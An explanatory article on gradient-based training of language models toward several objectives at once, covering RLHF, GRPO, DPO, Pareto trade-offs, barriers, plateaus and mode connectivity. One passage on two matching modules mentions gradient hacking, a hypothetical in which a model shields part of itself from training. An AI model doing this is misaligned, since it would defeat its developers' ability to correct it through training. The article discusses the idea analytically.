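# Gradient-based training when several requirements must be met together

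## Several requirements on one model, and three ways training can fail to meet them

Gradient-based training is the standard method for building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A training program measures the model's error, changes the model slightly in the direction that reduces that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers usually want several properties in the same model. For example, they want an assistant that answers questions well, does not invent facts and refuses to help with a poisoning. A demand for several properties at once is a joint requirement. An objective is a quantity that training tries to raise or lower, such as a score for helpfulness.

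Each training step uses information only about models very close to the current one, so training may fail to reach a model that meets every requirement even when one exists. In other cases, no such model exists. A developer who sees the scores level off cannot tell from that alone which has happened.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software builds a response by drawing one token after another. Training changes the parameters, which determine these probabilities.

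The loss is a single number for how far the model falls short on some data, so lower is better. Where developers use a reward instead, higher is better, and the mathematics differs only by a minus sign. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter: the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter rises a little and all the others stay put. Together the entries give the direction of steepest increase. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

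θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. For example, a toy model with one parameter and the loss (θ − 3)² has a loss of 4 and a gradient of −4 at θ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves θ to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. The calculation used only the slope at θ = 1, so the step would have been the same even if there had been a far better model at θ = 50.

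### Training on preferences

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so later stages turn it into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes the classic recipe in three steps: fine-tune the model on example instructions and answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Leading developers now run many more rounds and mix in other methods, but the same parts recur.

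A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that returns one score for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs of responses in which a rater has marked one as better. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂) for scores r₁ and r₂, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The score applies to the response as a whole, whatever mix of qualities the rater had in mind.

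The third step typically uses a policy gradient. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.) The software samples responses from the current model, scores them, and computes for each an advantage A, the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline. It then moves the parameters in proportion to

A · ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y for prompt x. Responses above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The method has nothing to reinforce in a response that the model never produces.

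Because a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a model trained hard against it can earn high scores with poor text. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π₀, and maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Lambert notes that many recent training runs on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, omit the penalty. When it is kept, it penalizes all models far from the reference model, including good ones.

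Policy-gradient methods differ mainly in how they obtain the advantage and in how they limit the size of an update. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

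Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 32 of the 64 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about 7.9, so the update strongly reinforces the rare success. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, which is one reason implementations add a small constant to it, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. The training set-up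 in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) leaves such groups out and fills its batches with samples whose advantage is not zero. Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation because it magnifies the effect of prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. The variant Dr. GRPO drops this division, which also weakens the reinforcement of a lone success.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the sampling. It takes pairs of a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ and minimises, averaged over the pairs,

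−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The square bracket measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, starting from the reference model. DPO is simple and takes little compute, but its loss depends only on this gap, so in practice the probabilities of both responses can fall, provided that the rejected one's falls faster. Some of the freed probability may go to responses that nobody compared. Lambert adds a second suspected weakness, that the pairs usually come from other or earlier models, and puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in the comparisons he reviews.

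None of these formulas includes more than one objective. A developer can ask raters for one overall judgement, or collect separate judgements and combine them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, with a separate set of pairs and a separate DPO loss for each objective. The same prompt can then appear in a helpfulness pair that favours one kind of answer and a harmlessness pair that favours another.

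### Helpful, honest and harmless

The best-known joint requirement for language models comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because they are simple and memorable, but admitted that the words are also ambiguous.

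A helpful assistant always tries to act in people's best interests. It makes a clear attempt at the task, answers concisely, asks for missing details, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as one for help building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant tries to give accurate information and avoid deceiving anyone. This includes being calibrated, so 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be true. Honesty also applies to what the assistant conveys about its own abilities, where imitating the answers of a modest expert is not enough. A harmless assistant tries not to harm people. It does not insult or discriminate, it politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and it takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. What counts as harm varies with the culture and the situation.

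Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness overlap. Askell and colleagues argue that honesty could follow from the other two, since people value it, but they list it separately because it deserves its own attention. They considered a fourth word, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to correction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response, so one choice covered two requirements. Harmlessness data came from separate conversations in which people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Commercial products add further requirements. Paunova's *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that must also be brief and keep to the company's tone.

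### Comparing models on several objectives

With one objective, any two models have an order. With several they may not. Here are invented scores out of 100 for three models:

| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Y | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| Z | 60 | 70 | 55 |

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. X dominates Z because it ties on honesty and is better on the other two objectives. Y also dominates Z. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it, so X and Y are Pareto-optimal among these three.

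That definition depends on which models are available. If a fourth model scored 85, 80 and 90, it would dominate all the others, and the apparent trade-off between X and Y would have come mostly from those two particular models rather than from helpfulness and harmlessness themselves.

### Conflict, barrier and plateau

A conflict exists when no available model does best on every objective. The clearest cases set one person's interests against another's. If someone asks for help building a bomb to use on other people, no response serves both that person and the intended victims. Askell and colleagues distinguish this from tension within one person's interests, such as when honest feedback on someone's poem will hurt them. They regard the second kind as superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all come down to what is good for that person. Whether objectives conflict can also depend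 on the instructions to raters, even in the bomb case. Askell and colleagues' notes ask the assistant to attempt the task "as long as this isn't harmful", and a rater who follows that condition will not mark a refusal down as unhelpful.

A barrier is a stretch of worse performance on a path between two models. For example, an assistant might answer vague requests by guessing what the user meant, when a better assistant would ask one short question and then write an answer that fits the reply. Assistants partway between the two might ask pointless questions, or ask a good one and ignore the reply, and raters may well like those less than the guesser. If so, small steps towards asking lower the score, and gradient-based training reverses them. The starting model may be a local optimum, which no small change improves although a better model exists further away. But another path may avoid the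 barrier. The assistant might first learn to use extra details in conversations where users volunteer them, and only then learn to ask. Barriers block training fully only if every usable path has one, and a model with billions of parameters has a great many paths.

On a plateau, the gradient is close to zero even though better models exist. Suppose a manager wants a weekly rota that respects the wishes of twelve employees, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the rota satisfies all twelve and 0 otherwise. A rota that satisfies eleven gets the same reward as nonsense. If one response in ten thousand succeeds, a GRPO group of 64 contains no success more than 99% of the time, so almost every update is zero. At a barrier, by contrast, the gradient pushes the model away from the better behaviour.

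People confuse the three because the joint score stops rising in each, and the standard mathematical test does not separate them. Chen and colleagues call a point Pareto-critical if, judging by the gradients alone, no direction of change improves every objective at once. When the parameters can move in any direction, every Pareto-optimal model passes this test, but so does a local optimum in front of a barrier or any point on a perfectly flat plateau. Their proof that their method converges to a Pareto-critical point therefore does not show whether the objectives conflict. Finding a single model that does better on every objective would show that the compromise was avoidable. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A developer has to choose a trade-off when objectives conflict, try another route or starting point when there is a barrier, and use partial credit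 or easier tasks when there is a plateau.

### A running example

A small example will serve to make the mathematics concrete. Its figures are invented. A user asks in what year a village library opened, and the model does not know. At present it answers with a confident guess. It could change in two ways: (A) admit that it does not know, and (B) suggest how to find out, for instance by writing to the county archive. Raters score the possible responses as follows:

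| Response | A: admits not knowing | B: suggests how to find out | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | no | no | 1.0 |
| Admission alone | yes | no | 0.6 |
| Suggestion alone | no | yes | 0.7 |
| Admission and suggestion | yes | yes | 1.5 |

A human writer could go from the first row to the last in one revision. Training has to get there through small changes in probability, and the gradient at the first row determines the direction of the first change.

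## What the gradient shows when two changes pay off only together

In the library example, gradient-based training may or may not move a model from the confident guess to the combined answer, depending on which probabilities training can adjust separately.

### Two independent habits

Suppose that training can adjust only two numbers: x, the probability that the model admits not knowing, and y, the probability that it suggests how to find out. The model decides each independently, as if by two coin tosses. It then gives the confident guess with probability (1 − x)(1 − y), the admission alone with probability x(1 − y), the suggestion alone with probability (1 − x)y, and both with probability xy. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding up gives the expected score:

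S(x, y) = 1 − 0.4x − 0.3y + 1.2xy

Each change by itself costs 0.4 or 0.3, and the last term is the bonus for having both. The two entries of the gradient, called partial derivatives, give the slope for each habit:

∂S/∂x = −0.4 + 1.2y

∂S/∂y = −0.3 + 1.2x

Admitting ignorance more often raises the score only if y is above 1/3, and suggesting more often raises it only if x is above 1/4. At x = 1/4 and y = 1/3, both slopes are zero and the score is 0.9. If u = x − 1/4 and v = y − 1/3, the score is 0.9 + 1.2uv. This point is a saddle point, because from there raising both x and y improves the score, as does lowering both, but raising one while lowering the other reduces it.

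At a start of (0.1, 0.1), the slopes are −0.28 and −0.18, so training makes both habits rarer. That makes both slopes more negative, and training ends with a model that has neither habit and scores 1.0. At a start of (0.4, 0.4), the slopes are 0.08 and 0.18, so both habits grow until the model always does both and scores 1.5. The second start has the lower initial score, 0.912 against 0.942, so a developer who chose the higher-scoring of the two models to train further would end up with the worse model.

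A score above 0.9 requires u and v to have the same sign, so the models that score above 0.9 form two separate regions, one around the confident guess and one around the combined answer. Every path between them dips to 0.9 or below. If both habits grow at the same rate from zero, the score does not return to 1.0 until each has a probability of 58%. In a real network, x and y would depend on other parameters, typically through the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model. This multiplies each slope by a positive factor, which doesn't change its sign, so the two runs end in the same places.

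### Choosing among whole responses

Suppose the model has one adjustable number, a logit, for each of the four whole responses. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. At the same starting point, the combined response has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the average rating is again 0.942. Exact policy gradient, which uses the true average instead of a sample, changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) bases its analysis on this formula.

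| Response | Probability | Rating | Advantage | Slope for its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 0.81 | 1.0 | +0.058 | +0.047 |
| Admission alone | 0.09 | 0.6 | −0.342 | −0.031 |
| Suggestion alone | 0.09 | 0.7 | −0.242 | −0.022 |
| Admission and suggestion | 0.01 | 1.5 | +0.558 | +0.006 |

The combined response has the largest advantage and a positive slope, and this time training does reach it. The barrier has gone, although the ratings and the starting behaviour are the same. With independent habits, a model halfway between the guess and the combined answer produces all four responses equally often and averages 0.95. With four separate logits, it can give the guess half the time and the combined answer the other half, with no lone admissions or lone suggestions, and average 1.25.

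Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the best choice in the tabular setting, where every action in every situation has its own logit. Mei and colleagues later showed that, for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward after t updates falls short of the best possible by at most a constant divided by t. If training starts with K equally likely responses, the bound is 5K²/t, or 80/t for four responses. From other starts, the constant depends on the lowest probability the best response has during training, and it can be very large.

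Those proofs assume exact averages. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for the more realistic case of a single choice with sampled responses and noisy rewards, provided that no two average rewards are equal. The result holds with probability one for any constant learning rate. More aggressive methods, such as natural policy gradient, are faster with exact gradients but lack this guarantee, because they can settle on one response before sampling the others enough.

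A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a suggestion can depend on whether the model has just admitted ignorance. This makes it more flexible than independent coin tosses, though it has no separate logit for every possible response. Let y₁ be the probability of a suggestion after an admission. The slope of the score with respect to y₁ is 0.9x, which is positive whenever the model makes any admissions. The score can therefore rise without a dip if the model first learns to follow its admissions with a suggestion and then, once about 45% of them come with one, makes admissions more often. But following the gradient from the same start raises y₁ while also making admissions rarer, which leaves the model fewer examples from which to learn to add the suggestion.

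*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies models with fewer adjustable weights than responses. Each response has a fixed list of features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The independent habits fit this description, with one feature for the admission and one for the suggestion. In one of the paper's examples, a model with two weights chooses among four responses that earn 9, 8, 7 and 6. Training can stall on the response that earns 8, because its plateau on the surface of average reward borders only the plateaus for 7 and 6.

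One condition in the convergence proof is that some choice of weights ranks the responses in the same order as their rewards. The independent habits fail this condition because the confident guess outranks both single changes only if both weights are negative, and then the combined response ranks last. Meeting the condition isn't enough by itself, since another of the paper's examples meets it and training still fails from some starting points.

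Whether the library example contains a barrier therefore depends on the parameterisation (how the adjustable numbers determine behaviour). A table of ratings is not enough to determine this, and finding out whether large networks have such barriers requires measurement.

### How slow the escape can be

Even if training converges to the combined response in the limit, that response can lose probability early on. In the table above, the guess's logit rises more than eight times as fast as the combined response's, so at first the combined response becomes less likely. With a learning rate of 0.4, its probability falls from 1% to about 0.3% over the first six or seven hundred updates, then recovers and overtakes the guess's after roughly two thousand.

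The poor responses cause the delay. Responses with only the admission or only the suggestion pull the average down to 0.942, which gives the guess a positive advantage even though a better response exists. The update then multiplies that advantage by the guess's probability of 0.81, but multiplies the combined response's much larger advantage by only 0.01. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. It weakens only as the poor responses become rare and stop pulling the average below the guess's reward.

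Small differences in the starting probabilities can greatly change how long training takes. Mei and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with 94% of the probability on the worst. When the best response started with 5% and the second-best with 1%, training was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When they swapped these two probabilities, the model first moved towards the second-best response and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

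Training can take far longer when decisions form a chain. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with at most three actions in each state, where learning a good action in one state has to wait for progress in earlier ones. Each key state needs at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two states before. The total number of updates therefore grows exponentially or faster with the number of steps that matter, even with exact gradients and all actions equally likely at the start. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, so the result doesn't show how common such slow training is.

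Changing the update can shorten the wait. One common method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, which helps keep the probabilities of rare responses from falling close to zero. Mei and colleagues proved that training then converges exponentially fast, though to a slightly different target, in which each response's probability is proportional to e^(r/τ) for reward r and bonus strength τ. In the library example with τ = 0.1, the combined response has a probability of about 99% under that target.

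Mei and Osband instead multiply each term of the update by σ(A · (−log π) / η), where A is the advantage, π is the response's probability and η here is a temperature, not the learning rate. This weighting preserves most of the contribution from rare successes but little of that from rare failures. As η approaches zero, responses with a negative advantage drop out of the update entirely. In the example in the table above, the combined response then becomes more likely from the first update.

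They also tested their method on a small image classifier that they had first trained to give one wrong digit for every image. The classifier recovered equally well however long this bad training had lasted, up to 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, longer bad training led to a higher final error. Their guarantee covers only models with separate logits. In a counterexample with one shared parameter, an action has a reward of 10 in one situation and -100 in another, and the two situations are equally common. Ordinary policy gradient correctly learns to avoid the action. The zero-temperature version ignores the rare large losses and keeps choosing the action 1 time in 11.

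### When every single slope is zero

For any function f that has a gradient at a point θ, a small step of length ε in a direction d changes the value by

f(θ + εd) − f(θ) = ε (d₁ ∂f/∂θ₁ + d₂ ∂f/∂θ₂ + …) + terms of order ε²

The slope of a combined step is a weighted sum of the slopes for each parameter alone, so if every partial derivative is zero, the slope is zero in every combined direction too. This qualifies the common claim that gradient descent can find changes that work only together because it changes all parameters at once. At (0.1, 0.1) in the library example, raising both habits at the same rate has a slope of −0.28 − 0.18 = −0.46. Raising them together doesn't help there because the bonus for having both is still too small to outweigh the penalties for each.

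Changing two variables together can increase a function even where its gradient is zero. Take f(x, y) = xy at the origin. Its partial derivatives, y and x, are both zero there, and changing x or y alone leaves f at zero. But increasing both by 0.1 raises f by 0.01, and increasing both by ε raises it by ε². This gain is second order, so the gradient does not show it, and gradient ascent that starts exactly at the origin never moves.

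Training rarely stays at the point where the gradient is zero if anything disturbs it. For this function, each update with learning rate η multiplies x + y by 1 + η and x − y by 1 − η, so the sum grows in size and the difference shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.01, a disturbance of one millionth in x + y reaches 1 after about 1,400 updates. Training on random batches constantly produces such disturbances, as long as the noise changes x + y.

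However, noise can push training off a saddle in either direction. The function xy is also positive when both numbers are negative, and a negative disturbance grows as fast as a positive one. In the library example, one direction leads from the saddle to the combined answer and the other to the confident guess. Small noise also won't dislodge a model that has already settled on the guess, because slopes of −0.4 and −0.3 push it back after every nudge. If x and y are probabilities and the reward is only xy, with no penalty for making one change alone, nothing pushes the model back, but the slopes near zero are so small that training is on a plateau.

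### Two modules that must match

*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (Leo Gao, 2021) uses a thought experiment to argue against picturing gradient descent as a faster form of trial and error. In it, a network contains two identical modules and a combining function that compares their outputs. The function passes the value on if they agree and produces zero or nonsense if they differ. A model might try this design for gradient hacking, a hypothetical in which it protects part of itself from training.

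A genetic algorithm copies a model with random mutations and keeps the copies that perform well. It will almost never mutate both modules in the same way, so nearly every copy with a changed module fails. Gao argues that gradient descent easily changes both modules together.

A smooth version with one number per module makes this concrete. Let the modules output a and b, let m be their average, and let the loss be

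L = ½(m − 1)² + 5,000 (a − b)²

Modules a and b both start at 0 and should be at 1. Moving only a to 0.1 raises the loss from 0.5 to about 50, while moving both to 0.1 lowers it to 0.405. Yet the partial derivative of the loss at the start is −½ for each module, because the matching penalty grows with the square of the mismatch and so adds no slope while the modules agree. Gradient descent therefore raises both equally. In the library example each habit had a negative slope by itself at the start, whereas here each module has a helpful slope and only large separate changes do harm.

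The first commenter to object agreed about the direction of the gradient but disputed the speed of training. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, which the condition number measures. In the toy loss, a learning rate above 0.0001 makes any mismatch between the modules grow with each update. At a rate of 0.0001, the modules need about 14,000 updates to halve their distance from the target. The commenter added that the set of matching modules in a real network would generally be curved, so even a step that keeps the modules equal to first order would create a slight mismatch.

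One reply was that rounding in computer arithmetic forces the combining function to tolerate small differences, and that symmetry should keep the modules near the middle of the permitted strip. The objector rejected the symmetry argument, and the toy loss supports the objection. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies a mismatch by nearly 2,000, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 1 after five updates. Unless the arithmetic is exactly symmetrical and the matching set is straight, steps must be about as small as the tolerance.

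Another commenter gave a better reply. Training produced the modules, so they would never be exactly equal, and many networks add further randomness by switching off units during training. A check sharp enough to stop gradient descent would have made the network useless long before. This argument is persuasive for a check that arose through training, but less so for one that a programmer inserts into a finished network.

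Another objection supposes that a network relies on two separate computations, such as an animal's size and its number of legs, and that each has a hidden fault that spoils it under the same rare condition. Repairing one doesn't help while the other still fails, so each partial derivative is close to zero and gradient descent leaves both faults in place. One reply was that if neither repair has any slope alone, the two together have none either. That is true, but repairing both could still help. If p and q measure how far training has repaired each fault, the benefit behaves like pq near the origin. Gao's example doesn't show that gradient descent would remove these faults, because his modules have a first-order slope and the faults don't.

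The contrast with genetic algorithms also depends on the size of the mutations. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) analyses a simple algorithm that keeps the best of a parent and its M mutated copies. When mutations are very small, the algorithm follows the gradient on average, behaving like gradient descent with a limit on the step length and added noise. This fits the matching-modules example, where raising *a* alone improves the loss if the change is below 0.0001, because the gain is then larger than the penalty. Random mutation fails in Gao's story because its steps are large compared with the tolerance, and gradient descent with steps that large would fail too.

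### Fitness valleys in evolution

Biologists have studied the same problem for about a century using a fitness landscape, in which each position is a genetic variant and height is its reproductive success. Natural selection pushes a population uphill, so it can become stuck on a lower peak. The lecture *Can Evolution Cross Adaptive Valleys?* (Rogers, 2015) gives the example of snails. Shells that coil to the left work as well as shells that coil to the right, but the two types can't mate with each other, so whichever is rarer is at a disadvantage. Shells coil to the right in most snail populations and to the left in some, so populations must have switched at some point.

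Geneticists call it sign epistasis when a mutation helps on one genetic background and harms on another. Both changes in the library example affect the rating this way. The admission lowers the rating by 0.4 on its own but raises it by 0.8 once the suggestion is there. The suggestion lowers it by 0.3 on its own but raises it by 0.9 once the admission is there. If the changes are made one at a time, the first one therefore lowers the rating in either order.

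When more changes are needed, there are more orders in which they can occur. In 2006 Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together give strong resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. As *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* describes, they built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. Five mutations can occur in 120 orders. All 120 would be open to natural selection if every mutation helped on every background, but only one of the five did. *Antibiotics as selectors and accelerators of diversity in the mechanisms of resistance* reports that selection could follow 18 of the 120 orders. Selection could therefore still reach the best variant, even though most orders were blocked.

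Other landscapes do trap some populations. *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* reports simulations of a malaria parasite's evolution towards drug resistance, with 100,000 runs on each of 750 landscapes. About 93% of the runs ended at one of two variants with very high resistance that the experiments could not tell apart, and the other 7% ended at a double mutant that ranked only fifth.

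Evolution is noisy too, because chance can spread a harmful mutation in a small population. This random drift may carry the population down into a fitness valley and up the other side. Rogers describes an experiment by Burch and Chao, who repeatedly restarted a population of viruses from a single individual until its fitness collapsed. When they then started each new colony from more viruses, the population recovered through new mutations and settled on a different peak. Drift takes much longer to cross a valley in a larger population. If the valley lowers fitness by 5%, a population of 100 needs on average about a million generations to cross it, and one of 500 needs about 10²³. Rogers lists many things that could speed this up, including ridges across the valley and a landscape that changes over time, but says nobody knows which of them matter in nature.

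A valley can also seem to exist only because of the routes a researcher tried. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* compares paths between two related bacterial enzymes that differ at 163 positions, using a protein language model to estimate how plausible each intermediate is. One hundred paths that made the changes in random order passed through intermediates with poor scores. On ten paths found by a guided search, every intermediate scored between the two enzymes. These scores are predictions, not laboratory measurements, and the search required only that fitness stay high along the path, whereas natural selection requires each step to improve fitness.

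## Whether barriers separate good models in large networks

In the library example, a barrier existed when training could adjust only two independent habits, and it disappeared when each response had its own logit. Large networks fall between these cases. Researchers look for barriers in them by measuring the loss along paths between trained models. Most early measurements were on image classifiers, and in newer work on language models, researchers mostly compare models that share a starting point.

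### How to measure a barrier

Take two trained networks of the same design, with parameters θ_A and θ_B. The straight path between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t) θ_A + t θ_B

for t from 0 to 1. Every t gives a complete network whose loss a researcher can measure. The usual definition of the barrier is the highest loss on the path minus the average loss of the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.2 and 0.3 and the path peaks at 1.0, the barrier is 0.75. The average is a fair baseline only when the ends are about equally good. A training run that starts at the worse end has to climb 0.7.

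High loss along the straight line between two trained models doesn't show that a barrier separates them, because a curved path may keep the loss low. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, look for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. If the loss stays low along the whole path, the two models are connected. Nobody can check every path through millions of dimensions, so the best path found gives only an upper limit on the true barrier.

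### From a random start to a trained network

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, measured the loss of seven neural networks along the straight line from their random starting parameters to their trained ones. The networks included classifiers of handwritten digits and a model of English text. On most of these lines, the loss fell smoothly all the way. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, had a wide but low barrier near the start. One generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but its training path went around it.

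Someone who knew the right direction in advance could have trained most of these networks with a single search along a line. Gradient descent isn't given that direction, and its path strayed from the line. Goodfellow and colleagues had also picked networks already known to perform well, and they acknowledged that their result might mean either that training rarely meets obstacles or that it works only where there are none.

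### Curved paths between separate runs

Two networks trained from different random starts usually have a high barrier on the straight line between them. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, the error rate was 90%, no better than guessing. For two newer designs, it peaked at 80% and 66%.

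They then replaced the line with two segments joined at a bend. Their program kept both ends fixed, picked a random point on the path, and moved the bend slightly to reduce the loss there. After many repetitions, the loss and the error rate were nearly constant along the whole path. The networks along it also differed in their predictions, since combining the predictions of one end with those of a network 40% of the way along reduced errors as much as combining those of the two ends.

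Draxler and colleagues found similar paths independently. They placed a chain of networks between the two ends, moved each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more wherever the loss between neighbours was high. For each design they connected ten trained networks. These are some of their averages, where an untrained network would have a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes:

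| Network and data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| DenseNet-40-12, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

Barriers were smaller in wider and deeper networks, and larger on the harder data. The peak loss for DenseNet-40-12 is almost six times the loss at the ends, but it is still low compared with the loss during most of training. A network of this design first got below the peak loss in epoch 205 of 266 (an epoch is one pass through the data).

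Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes these paths possible. Their example is a network that must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two hidden neurons suffice, and swapping their roles gives an equally good network. But with only two neurons, the network misclassifies at least one input during any gradual swap. A third neuron removes this barrier. It first takes over the role of one neuron, which can then change without affecting the network's output. Similarly, a large model might be able to learn a new behaviour alongside an old one and switch once the new one works.

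Later, *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) went beyond isolated paths and found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the evidence to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn by comparing examples. There is still no general theorem. *Model Merging* (2026), a review, notes that the theoretical results rule out isolated bad valleys only in the settings they cover, not in arbitrary deep networks.

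### Straight lines and reordered neurons

The choice of starting point affects whether error stays low along a straight line between two trained networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with the data in a different random order. They counted the two results as connected if the error on the line between them rose by less than two percentage points.

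When they copied the networks before any training, only copies of the smallest network stayed connected. For the others, the error midway between the trained copies rose to the level of guessing. But copies of ResNet-20 made after 3% of training stayed connected, as did copies of the larger ResNet-50 made after 20%. The shorter remaining training time did not explain this, because giving later copies a full-length run made no difference in the networks they checked. The order of the data early in training can therefore determine which region a network ends up in, and later differences in order mostly leave it there.

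Some of the barrier between separate runs comes from how researchers compare the networks. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But halfway along the straight line between the two-neuron network above and its swapped copy, both neurons have the same weights. They act as a single neuron, which cannot do the task, so the line has a barrier even though the networks at its ends compute the same function.

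Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, removed this effect by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before drawing the line. Their fastest method, which takes seconds to minutes, goes through the layers in turn, pairing neurons with similar weights, until no reordering improves the match. The barrier fell to zero for digit classifiers and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it fell by 67%. A barrier remained for ResNets of normal width and for networks early in training.

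Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed two good solutions to the same task for which no reordering of the hidden units removes the barrier on the straight line between them. These solutions did not come from ordinary training, so barrier-free connections seem to depend on how networks are trained as well as on their design.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger loss of performance from merging than Ainsworth and colleagues did. According to *BUMP* (2026), the original success required networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline and a particular method of rescaling signals between layers, though researchers soon extended the result to other rescaling methods. *BUMP* credits Theus and colleagues with finding, in 2025, the first straight low-loss paths between separately trained transformers, the design behind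 large language models. Finding these paths required a broader class of changes than reordering neurons.

### Small networks that do get stuck

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proved that gradient descent can encounter true local minima even in a very simple problem. A target network sums the outputs of k neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A second network of the same kind, with n neurons, is trained to reproduce the target's outputs. If n is at least k, a solution with zero loss exists.

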